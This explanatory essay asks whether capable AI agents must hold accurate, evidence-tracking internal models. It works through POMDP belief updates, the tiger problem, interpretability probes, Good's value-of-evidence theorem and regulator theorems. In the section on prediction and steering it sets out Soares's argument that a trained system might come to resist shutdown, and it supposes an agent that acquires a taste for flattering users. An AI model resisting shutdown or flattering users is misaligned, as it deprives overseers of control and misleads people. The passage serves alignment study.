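# Must goal-directed AI systems track evidence in their internal representations?

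## What it means for an AI system to track evidence

An AI system tracks evidence when its internal states change with new observations roughly as those observations warrant. For example, a delivery robot whose wheel slips on a wet floor tracks evidence if the slip lowers its internal estimate of grip by about as much as one slip justifies. Tracking evidence does not require consciousness or beliefs in the full human sense. The question is whether a system that has become good at reaching goals through training must have such states, or can succeed with a partial or wrong picture of its surroundings.

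If pursuing goals requires accurate beliefs, anyone who knows what a system can do also knows a good deal about what it has learned, and may be able to extract that knowledge from the system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that several AI safety proposals need an accurate model of the agent and its environment, for instance to check a plan before the agent carries it out. People may well lack such a model for the environments where capable agents work, but if engineers could extract one from the agent itself, they could use that instead. If pursuing goals does not require accurate beliefs, a system can be both capable and badly mistaken, and its past successes are a poor guide to what it will do once the mistake matters.

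### Policies, goals and world models

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system has observed so far, and its goal if it receives one, to its next action. Today the rule is usually a neural network, and the network's *activations* are the numbers it computes between input and output. The *state* of the environment is everything about it at a given moment that affects what happens next. A *transition probability* is the chance that taking a given action in one state leads to a particular next state. For example, a robot commanded to roll forward might move with probability 0.9 and stay where it is with probability 0.1.

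A policy is *goal-directed* to the extent that it brings about specified outcomes from many starting points. Richens and colleagues make this precise with policies that take the goal as an input. The simplest goals are states of the world to reach, and harder goals require reaching several states in a set order. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Its performance is the probability that it succeeds, and its *regret* is the fraction by which that probability falls short of the best possible policy's. If the best policy would succeed in 80 runs out of 100 and the robot succeeds in 72, its regret is 8/80, or 10 per cent. Regret measures only competence, so a robot can have low regret without consistent preferences or sound reasoning.

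*World model* is a looser term. Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use it for learned simulators and video generators, among other things, and that even a policy can count as containing a world model. In its most useful sense, a world model is anything in a system that suffices to predict how the system's environment responds to actions. Engineers sometimes build one in as a separate part. An *implicit* world model is one that researchers can recover from a system that wasn't built to contain it. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent must have an implicit world model if it can fully observe its environment and has low regret on enough multi-step goals.

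### Belief states and Bayes' rule

An agent often cannot see the state of its environment. Such an environment is *partly observed*, and its formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a robot in an office building, where a corridor can look like a corner and a command to move sometimes fails. A robot that reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in every spot that looks the same. To do better, it has to keep some information from the past. Ideally, it keeps a *belief state*, the probability distribution over hidden states that Bayes' rule gives from everything observed so far.

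Write $b(s)$ for the present probability of state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new probability of state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

Here $T$ is the transition probability, $O$ is the probability of observing $o$ when the action has led to $s'$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The sum is the prediction step, which shifts the old probabilities to the states the action is likely to have led to. Multiplying by $O$ then corrects the prediction using what the agent observed. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, warn that without the prediction step the probabilities are wrong whenever the state can change, a mistake they found in an earlier version of their own algorithm.

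Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example. A corridor has four squares in a row, and the robot's goal is the third, which it can recognise. The other three look identical, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. When it tries to step east, it moves west instead one time in ten, and it stays put if a move would take it past either end. The robot steps east and does not see the goal. The probabilities for squares one, two and four are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second step with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, although it has seen only identical squares.

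An agent with the correct belief state could not earn more reward by knowing any further detail of the past, so the belief state is sufficient for choosing the best action. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) stresses that whether an agent needs a belief state is a separate question, then proves that an agent with low regret on suitable prediction tasks must hold something like one in memory. A belief state that comes from a correct model is also *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, when it gives a state a probability of 0.85, that state obtains 85 per cent of the time.

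### The tiger problem

In a standard toy example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the reward's door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

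The agent's belief starts at 0.5 for each side. Opening either door would then yield (10 − 100)/2 = −45 points on average, so the agent should listen. If it hears a growl on the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, which is still worse than losing 1 point to listen again. A second growl on the left raises the probability to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the value of opening the right-hand door to about +6.7. If the second growl had come from the right instead, the belief would have returned to 0.5.

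The tiger is most likely on the left after either one growl or two, but the best action is different in each case. An agent that stored only its best guess would lack the information it needs to choose between opening a door and listening again. Calibration alone is not enough either. An agent that ignored every growl and always kept its belief at 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, since the tiger is on the left half the time, but it would never find out where the tiger was.

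But the agent can store a simple count instead of a probability. Each growl multiplies or divides the odds by the same factor, 0.85/0.15, so the belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other. Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best long-run policy is to listen until one side leads by two growls, then open the opposite door. If the agent starts with even odds, it can make the same choices as a full Bayesian calculation by counting left growls minus right growls, from −2 to 2, and resetting the count to zero when it opens a door.

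The number two is itself a piece of knowledge about this world. If listening were right only 65 per cent of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues report, the agent would have to wait for a lead of five. The same arithmetic as before gives the beliefs and the average value of opening the door away from the growls:

| Lead in growls | Belief at 85% reliability | Value of opening | Belief at 65% reliability | Value of opening |
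|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.65 | −28.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 (open) | 0.78 | −14.7 |
| 3 | | | 0.86 | −4.9 |
| 4 | | | 0.92 | +1.5 |
| 5 | | | 0.96 | +5.2 (open) |

At 65 per cent reliability, opening the door at a lead of four already gives a positive average result, but listening more uses few points compared with a loss of 100. An agent that kept its threshold of two in the less reliable world would lose about 15 points on average each time it opened a door, even though it counted correctly.

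That failure shows the difference between a model of how the world works and an estimate of its current state. The model covers how reliable the growls are and how the tiger is reshuffled, which stay the same in every round. The estimate covers where the tiger is now, and it changes with each growl. The counter agent's estimate is its count, and whatever model it has is in its threshold and its rules for adding and resetting. Researchers use "world model" for both, but Richens and colleagues reserve the term for the dynamics and distinguish it from work that looks inside networks only for a representation of the current state. The boundary can shift, though. Zhu notes that an agent in an unfamiliar environment may need its history to work out how that environment behaves, even when it can observe the current state fully. An agent that did not know whether its hearing was 85 or 65 per cent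 reliable would have to estimate that as well.

### Four claims about one agent

Suppose a neural network trained on the tiger problem behaves exactly like the counter. Saying that it "knows where the tiger is" could mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: that its policy carries information about the world, that its activations encode that information, that it uses the information, or that it updates the information correctly.

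An agent's choices are enough to establish that its policy carries information. If the network plays well, an observer who watches it wait for a lead of two and then open the opposite door can infer where the tiger probably is, and that growls in this world are more than 65 per cent reliable, without looking inside the network. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also relies only on behaviour, and they say explicitly that it doesn't show what the agent does with the model or what it knows in any deeper sense.

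The activations encode the count if somebody could recover it from them. Whenever the growls change what the network does, the activations must contain some trace of them, because the growls can affect the output only through the activations. The activations may also encode much else, such as the order of the growls, which has no bearing on the best action. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reserves "encoded" for information that the model also uses, and calls other recoverable information merely "decodable". The broader definition above is more useful here because it leaves open whether the network uses the information.

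Philosophers have long held that carrying information is not enough to make an internal state a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink the printer had on hand, but it does not represent the ink, because no traveller uses that information to navigate. It does represent the streets, which travellers navigate by. Yetman adds that a traveller who holds the compass rose the wrong way round will reliably get lost *because of* the map, so using a representation does not guarantee success. Similarly, the tiger network could hold a perfect count that has no effect on which door it opens, or it could act on a wrong count.

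Correct updating is the most demanding of the four. A network might add two for each growl on the left and one for each growl on the right. Its activations would encode this lopsided tally and its choices would depend on it, but it would still open the wrong door too often. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding requires that a representation be capable of misrepresenting, partly because people study these systems to explain their failures.

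Language models are less clear-cut cases. Chattopadhayay and Halder, who gave the tiger problem to language-model agents, argue that an agent that rereads a transcript of past events may act differently after two histories that warrant the same belief. For example, "left, right, left" and "left" both leave a lead of one and a probability of 0.85. The counter has the same value after both histories, but a language model can still distinguish them. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that meets a few timeouts from a software service and records that the service has failed, though the cause may have been a temporary limit on requests. Because the agent has dropped that possibility, it avoids the service from then on and never gathers the observation that would correct its record.

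### Probes and interventions

Researchers use two main tools to test the claims about a network's insides. The first, a *probe*, is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations. For the tiger network, a researcher would record activations over many games, pair each record with the true count, fit the probe and test it on new games. High accuracy shows that the count can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. The probe may also do some of the computation itself. If it is trained to turn a count of two into the probability 0.97, it learns that conversion, and the probability may exist nowhere in the network. Richens and colleagues raise this ambiguity about probes in general.

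In an *intervention*, a researcher changes a network's activations partway through a computation and observes what happens to the output. If the tiger network uses its count, raising the count from one to two without changing the growls should make the network stop listening and open the right-hand door. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses both probes and interventions for Othello-GPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It holds that probes mainly support the claim that information about the board is present, while interventions mainly support the claim that the network's behaviour depends on that information.

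Probing activations and swapping them can lead to opposite conclusions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision models that count objects in a picture. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, but swapping those activations doesn't change the answer. In the middle layers, swapping changes the answer even though probes find little information about the count there. Someone using only probes would have wrongly concluded that the answer depends on those activations in the last layer rather than the middle ones.

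The results of interventions also need careful interpretation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that later parts of a network can partly make up for a disabled component, and that an effect on behaviour shows that a component matters but not what it does. If a nudge makes the tiger network open the right-hand door, it might have raised the count, lowered the threshold or acted directly on the output. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving predictions that distinguish one candidate explanation from the others. For example, if the nudge moves the count from zero to one, the network should keep listening, then open the right-hand door after one more growl on the left, or return to a count of zero after a growl on the right.

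## Why goal pursuit is thought to require accurate beliefs

People argued that capable agents must have accurate beliefs long before anyone could look inside a network to check. Some of the arguments are informal, and others are theorems that prove less than their titles imply.

### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into *prediction*, anticipating what one will observe, and *steering*, bringing about some outcomes rather than others. In the book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they argue that prediction, unlike steering, has an objective standard. Forecasts are all tested against the same world, so forecasters who start with the same information make more similar forecasts as they improve. For example, any model that becomes good at predicting the next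 frame from a webcam pointed at the sky will predict blue, grey or black, not plaid. Improvement at steering does not make goals more similar in this way, so two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war can both become more skilled and still have opposing aims.

Training favours honest probability estimates only under some scoring rules. Suppose a trainer rewards a model with the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If the model's own estimate for one of two outcomes is 80 per cent, reporting 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, but reporting certainty scores 0.8, so training favours false certainty. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the reported probability, the honest report is best. It scores −0.50 on average, while a report of 0.9 scores −0.54 and a report of certainty scores minus infinity if it is wrong. Developers use this logarithmic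 score to train language models to predict text.

Yudkowsky and Soares connect prediction with goals by appealing to the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem. They say that, roughly, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others either wastes resources or acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function, which measures how much it values each outcome. They illustrate the waste with Aesop's fox, who leaps for some grapes, fails, and decides that they were sour. If the fox later refuses the same grapes when they are easy to get, either the leaping was wasted effort or the refusal is a mistake.

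The theorem is too weak to support this argument. Its usual form takes the probabilities as given and derives only the utilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both from an agent's preferences, but it shows only that the agent acts *as if* it had them. The probabilities also need not be accurate, so a perfectly coherent agent can be confidently wrong about nearly everything. If trained systems have accurate beliefs, the accuracy must come from their contact with the world.

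Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that training pushes a system towards accurate beliefs but does not similarly push it towards the right goals. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", and a system that starts to acquire them tends to acquire more. The system's goals are a free parameter, and no comparable force pulls them towards those its developers prefer. Soares imagines developers who train a system not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and also train it to let its operators shut it down. Once the system becomes capable far beyond its training environments, Soares expects it to still avoid wishful thinking but no longer accept shutdown, because both wishful thinking and being shut down get in the way of almost any goal.

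The argument relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution, which gave people good general reasoning but no wish to maximise their number of descendants. The argument needs three premises to apply to a trained network's beliefs. One is that false beliefs reduce reward, which is not always true. A delivery robot that is wrong about the colour of the walls delivers its parcels just as well, so training on reward doesn't correct the mistake.

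Poor performance caused by a faulty representation must also lead training to correct that representation. Training adjusts whatever reduces the loss, which may be something else. Suppose a spill blocks a corridor one morning in ten and delays the robot by 50 minutes, but the robot acts as though spills happened one morning in twenty and caused 100-minute delays. The expected delay is five minutes in both cases, so when the robot plans its route in advance, it makes the same choices as a robot that had both numbers right. The errors stop cancelling when it encounters a spill and takes a 70-minute detour to avoid a 50-minute wait. The last premise is therefore that the system encounters the cases in which its mistake matters while it can still learn from them.

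A system that notices its own failures needs less help from its trainers to correct its beliefs. If a coding agent wrongly assumes that a library returns sorted results, its program fails, and the agent can trace the fault and drop the assumption. If the same agent has picked up an unwanted taste for flattering users, no failing program will reveal it. This is a good reason to expect beliefs to improve more reliably than goals, but self-correction works best where feedback is quick, as when a chess program plays out a line or a mathematical system runs a proof checker. Economic policy and moral philosophy offer nothing similar. Human mathematicians made progress for centuries without proof checkers by relying on a trained sense of which ideas fit together, but accuracy then depends on how good that sense is.

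The other half of Soares's asymmetry, that goals generalise badly, is more disputed. Learning what people want is often easier than learning how to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a dangerous virus can still be firmly against making one, so a system might learn its developers' preferences early and keep them as its abilities grow. The counterargument is that a system that keeps inventing options and concepts will reach situations in which nobody has tested those preferences. Both sides assume that the system's picture of the world will keep improving.

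### The value of free evidence

An older argument explains why an agent that already has probabilities and goals should want evidence. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly reflects its evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that evidence an ideal agent can get without giving anything up never lowers its expected utility, and raises it unless a single action would be best whatever the agent observed. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

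Suppose a robot can take a shortcut across a floor that may be wet, or go the long way round. The shortcut is worth 10 points if the floor is dry and −10 if it is wet, and the long way is always worth 4. The robot gives a dry floor a probability of 0.6. The shortcut is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, so the robot should go the long way and collect 4. Now give it a free moisture sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time:

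| | Sensor reads dry | Sensor reads wet |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this reading | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Probability that the floor is dry | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Value of the shortcut | +7.1 | −4.5 |
| Value of the long way | +4 | +4 |
| Best choice | Shortcut | Long way |

If the robot checks the sensor first, it expects 0.56 × 7.14 + 0.44 × 4 = 5.76 points, a gain of 1.76. If the sensor were right only 60 per cent of the time, a dry reading would raise the shortcut's value to only about 3.8. The robot would go the long way after either reading, so checking the sensor would gain it nothing.

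Good's proof is the same comparison in general form. Let $H_i$ be the possible states of the world, $E_k$ the possible observations, and $u_{ij}$ the utility of action $j$ in state $i$. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

An agent that observes before choosing can pick the best action for each observation, instead of committing to one action whatever it would have observed. It can still take the action it would have taken without looking, so being able to choose later can't hurt it.

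The proof assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action. It also assumes that looking at the evidence takes no money, time or computation and changes nothing except what the agent believes. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), rejects the general claim because looking sometimes alters the payoffs or somebody's prediction about the agent. Reading a friend's diary, for example, may answer a question but end the friendship. The proof also requires the agent to have precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the result doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories they consider.

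Good's argument calculates the expected gain from evidence using the agent's own probabilities, including its model of how reliable the evidence is. This is the assumption that matters most for trained systems. Suppose the robot treats its sensor as 80 per cent reliable, but the sensor is broken and gives random readings. The robot will take the shortcut half the time, for an average of 2 points, and the long way the other half, for 4. Its true average is 3, less than the 4 it would have earned by ignoring the sensor. Good's argument explains why an agent with a decent model of its evidence should use that evidence, but it gives no reason to think that training produces such an agent.

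### The world as its own model

Good's robot benefits from looking at the floor, but it does not need to remember anything afterwards. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built a research programme at MIT on a similar idea. Around 1990, he argued that robots do better when they use the world as its own model, because the world is always up to date and contains every detail. An internal copy becomes outdated unless the robot constantly works to keep it accurate, so a robot that senses its surroundings often enough may be better off without one.

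Brooks's group built robots out of simple behaviours that each connected sensors to motors fairly directly. One robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. When one part of Herbert had lined the robot up with something can-shaped, the wheels stopped turning. The part that moved the arm received no message that the robot had found a can. It checked only whether the wheels had stopped, then reached out. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that artificial life, the field that studies lifelike behaviour in simple artificial systems, has produced many other examples of success with no apparent model.

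Herbert's policy still contained information about offices and cans, because its designers had built it into the reflexes. Brooks claimed that success does not require an internal state that represents the world. This claim is most plausible when the agent can sense everything relevant at the moment it acts. It fails in the tiger problem, where the agent can no longer hear the earlier growls when it has to choose.

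### The good regulator theorem

Twenty years before Brooks's papers, the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, that a good regulator must model the system it regulates. They wanted to move model-making "from optional to compulsory". They thought their theorem also applied to the brain, which would have to learn by forming models of its surroundings.

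A *regulator* is anything that keeps outcomes under control despite disturbances, such as an airport control tower coping with snow and mechanical emergencies. In the theorem, the system is in a state $S$, drawn from a fixed probability distribution. The regulator responds with an action $R$, and the state and action together determine the outcome, $Z = \psi(R, S)$. The regulator's behaviour is the conditional distribution $p(R \mid S)$. It is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, $H(Z)$, which measures how spread out their distribution is and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

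The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, chooses at random between actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common across all states lowers the entropy. For example, moving from a 70–30 split between two outcomes to an 80–20 split lowers it from 0.88 to 0.72 bits. An optimal regulator therefore never produces different outcomes in the same state. It may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but one can remove that randomness without raising the entropy. The regulator's action is then a function of the system's state, $R = h(S)$. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, because $h$ maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

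The "every" in their title is too strong, since they acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense. They describe those regulators as "unnecessarily complex". Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, adds that a regulator without randomness isn't necessarily simpler to build, since removing the noise may take extra work.

The more serious problem is that a constant is also a function. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. A regulator that fixes the putter at 63 degrees is optimal and as simple as possible. Its action is a function of the hole's location, since it is 63 degrees for every location. The regulator therefore satisfies the theorem, but nobody could learn anything about the hole from the putter's angle.

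The example shows that the theorem does not guarantee that the regulator is a useful model of the system. It guarantees only that anyone who knows the system's state can work out what the regulator does, or $H(R \mid S) = 0$. For the regulator to be a useful model, its action would instead have to reveal something about the system, so $H(S \mid R)$ would have to be smaller than $H(S)$, but with the fixed putter the two are equal.

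Wentworth (2021) also objects, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so a device that merely copies its input to its output would count as a model. Thobani notes that low entropy is an odd standard of success, because a regulator can achieve it by reliably producing a bad outcome, such as always holding a living room at 60 degrees Celsius. Despite these problems, psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have continued to cite the theorem as proof that intelligent behaviour needs internal models.

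### The internal model principle

In the 1970s control theorists obtained a more demanding result, the *internal model principle*. Conant and Ashby had concentrated on regulators that sense a disturbance directly. The internal model principle applies to controllers that receive only an error signal, which is the difference between the target output and the actual output.

A car's cruise control, for example, may have to hold 100 kilometres an hour up a long, even hill. If the controller adds throttle only in proportion to the shortfall in speed, the car will stay slightly below 100 for the whole climb, because with no shortfall there would be no extra throttle. The usual remedy is a component that adds up the shortfall over time. The total grows until the car is back at 100 and then stays constant, supplying exactly the throttle needed for the hill. To cancel a disturbance that rises and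 falls, such as waves against a ship, the controller would need a component that oscillates at the same frequency. In classical linear control theory, a controller can remove the error completely only if it contains something that can generate the signal it must follow or cancel.

W. M. Wonham's later version drops the restriction to linear systems. Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* explains its three conditions. The controller must keep the joint system within a set of good states. An observer who watched the controller's states for long enough must be able to work out where the whole system started. And while the system is in a good state, the error signal is zero, so the controller's next state must depend only on its present state. It follows that each joint state the system settles into has its own controller state and that the two change in step, so anyone could follow the whole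 system by watching the controller alone.

A constant controller can't satisfy this if its environment keeps changing, so the fixed putter no longer counts. But the assumptions contain much of the conclusion. When a reader suggested that the theorem assumes its conclusion, Harwood replied, "That sounds about right", and added that the interesting claim is that real controllers meet the assumptions.

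Thobani argues that even this stronger principle covers things that plainly have no model, such as the suspension spring on a bicycle. Suppose the bicycle rolls over ground whose changes in height halve at each step until it is level. The height of the ground fixes the length of the spring, so the spring's states match the terrain one to one, and both stay constant once the ground is level. The spring meets all the conditions, but it predicts nothing. Its length matches the ground only because the ground is pressing on it at that moment.

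An obvious fix is to require the match to continue when the controller is cut off from its environment, but Thobani describes a rock that would meet this requirement. The rock is on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws it up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and the rock then stays put. Radioactive decay inside the rock serves as a clock. The rock's position records the first wave and its clock records the time, and together they determine the height of every later wave. The rock's states can therefore be grouped to match the waves perfectly, with no further contact. But unless the clock's states happen to follow a recognisable pattern, nobody could tell which group the rock was in without looking at the waves.

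Thobani concludes that mappings between two systems are easy to find, and that a genuine model must supply predictions that an agent uses to guide its actions. The running total in cruise control comes closer to meeting this standard than the spring or the rock, because the controller uses it to set the throttle, but it can't predict the next hill.

### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

Virgo and colleagues also start from the weakness of these theorems, but they give the observer a formal role. They ask whether an observer can consistently *interpret* a regulator's internal states as beliefs that it updates on evidence, rather than whether the regulator really contains a model. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, had already found a particular kind of such interpretation for controllers that satisfy the internal model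 principle. According to Virgo and colleagues, that result required the controller to fully observe the system it controls, and theirs does not.

The beliefs in their theorem are sets of possibilities without probabilities. Suppose a room warms by one degree each minute its heater is on and cools by one degree each minute it is off. After each minute, a sensor reports "cold" at 19 degrees, "hot" at 21 and nothing at 20. The heater switches on at "cold", switches off at "hot" and otherwise stays as it is. If the heater starts out on at 19 degrees, the room goes 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on, always staying within that range.

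In this cycle the room is at 19 or 20 degrees whenever the heater is heating, and at 20 or 21 whenever it is idle, so an observer can read each state as a belief that the temperature is in that range. Suppose the heater has been heating and the sensor reports nothing. A perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is now at exactly 20. The heater's state still means "19 or 20", which is vaguer but true. The definition allows an agent to forget in this way, but not to rule out anything that its earlier beliefs and the new observation leave possible.

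In general, let $G$ be the set of acceptable combinations of an agent state $x$ and an environment state $y$. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of combinations $R$ inside $G$ that the joint system never leaves once it has entered. (This $R$ is a set of states, unlike Conant and Ashby's $R$, which was an action.) The belief ascribed to the agent in state $x$ is

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

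Virgo and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic setting with discrete time steps, an agent is a good regulator in this sense if and only if these beliefs update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The beliefs are about the environment even when an organism regulates only its own body temperature.

Because the theorem is so general, the beliefs it lets an observer ascribe may be trivial. A doorstop has one state and never does anything, but it keeps the door open. An observer can ascribe to it the belief that the door is in one of the acceptable states. That belief never changes and is always true, much like the 50 per cent estimate of an agent that ignores every growl in the tiger problem. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme, with ascribed beliefs that would change in detail with each clue. Virgo and colleagues place many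 artificial-life agents between the two, which is how they reconcile their theorem with systems that seem to have no model.

They also stress that the observer chooses the boundary between the agent and its environment, the agent's goal, and the set $R$, and that another observer could ascribe different beliefs to the same system. If the ascribed beliefs vary from one internal state to another, those states carry information about the environment. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that they vary, so it can't show that a capable system must track evidence. Showing that would require a task that the doorstop can't do.

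### Storing information before the task is known

Wentworth proposed a way to do this in 2021. The regulator is first limited to some data about the system, rather than its true state. If it maximises expected utility and contains no unnecessary variation, it behaves exactly like a regulator that computes the Bayesian probability of each state and acts on those probabilities alone. But it may work quite differently inside. To ensure that the regulator itself contains the probabilities, Wentworth requires it to store information before receiving any indication of how that information will be used.

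Suppose the robot from the wet-floor example inspects the floor in the morning, makes a note, and learns that day's value of the long way round, $c$, only in the afternoon. Let $p$ be its probability that the floor is dry. The shortcut is worth $20p - 10$, so the robot should take it if $p$ is greater than $(10 + c)/20$. If $c$ is always 4, the robot needs to note only whether $p$ is above 0.7, so it can make the same note on mornings with $p = 0.75$ and $p = 0.85$. If $c$ is sometimes 6, the threshold on those days is 0.8, and the robot needs different notes for the two mornings. If $c$ can be anything from −10 to 10, then for any two different probabilities there is some value of $c$ at which the robot should choose differently. It must then record $p$ itself in some form, and recording anything more would waste memory.

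Wentworth's proof generalises this example. Four conditions together force the stored information to be equivalent to the Bayesian probabilities:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Some information arrives early, and the regulator must keep it until it acts.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
- The later tasks are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one task has a different best response.

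Unlike a constant policy or a doorstop, a regulator that meets these conditions must have different internal states whenever the evidence differs in a way that could matter later. The stored state doesn't have to look like a probability. In the tiger problem, for example, it can be a count of growls.

Trained networks do not obviously satisfy the conditions. None of them performs perfectly, and a network with spare memory can keep the raw sensor reading, as a language model does when it rereads a transcript. The result also doesn't cover features of the world that affect none of the later tasks. The probabilities are correct for the distribution that defines the problem, so a regulator optimised for one building could have the wrong probabilities for another.

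The anonymous essay *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that regulator theorems in general are close to trivial, because an agent needs to model only what bears on its utility. An agent with a single fixed goal needs to know only how good each policy is. That is why model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of its actions without learning how the environment works, can succeed. Wentworth replied that he agreed fully about Conant and Ashby's theorem and at least somewhat about his own.

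The objection is sound for a single goal, as the robot example shows, because one yes-or-no note is enough when $c$ never changes. It is much weaker when the same stored information must serve many goals, since the values of all those goals together may determine most of what there is to know. The theorem by Richens and colleagues also relies on a variety of goals, but it doesn't need Wentworth's requirements of perfect decisions and minimal memory.

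## Recovering a world model from the choices of a general agent

In the proof by Richens and colleagues, an observer who knows the environment's states and actions, but not its transition probabilities, gives the agent a series of specially built goals. The observer notes the agent's first move for each goal and calculates the transition probabilities from those moves. Since this procedure works on every sufficiently competent agent, every such agent's policy must contain a world model.

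### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent always sees the current state. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. This last condition rules out permanent damage, such as a robot falling down a stairwell and being unable to get back up.

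In each sub-goal, the agent must reach a state or take an action now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal may include alternative sequences of sub-goals. For example, a cleaning robot may have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or clean the living room before the kitchen and then return. The *goal depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest alternative, which is three here. "Eventually" has no deadline, so if the robot only has to reach its charger eventually, it succeeds however long it takes to get there.

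The competence assumption is that, for every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

Here $\delta$ is a limit on the agent's regret for each of these goals. The theorem requires that the agent never choose at random, but it sets no other conditions on how the agent works or how its developers trained it.

### The switching query

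Suppose a robot's building has a ramp, and the robot slips three times in ten when it rolls forward there. To learn this number, an observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Roll forward as the very first move. Then roll forward on the ramp ten times, slipping at most *k* times.
- Turn left as the very first move. Then roll forward on the ramp ten times, slipping more than *k* times.

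Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for rolling forward on the ramp and one for the outcome, so with the first move the goal has a depth of 21.

After its first move, the robot has nothing left to decide that affects its chances. It has to roll forward on the ramp ten times, it can always get back there sooner or later, and the slips are a matter of luck. The first move is therefore a bet on the number of slips, which follows a binomial distribution:

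| *k* | Chance of at most *k* slips | Chance of more than *k* slips | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Turn left |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Turn left |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Turn left |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Roll forward |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Roll forward |

The observer poses the goal with *k* = 0, then 1, 2 and so on. An optimal robot turns left up to *k* = 2 and rolls forward from *k* = 3, which is the median number of slips. With ten attempts, it switches there only if the probability of slipping is between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more attempts would narrow the range. The observer recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

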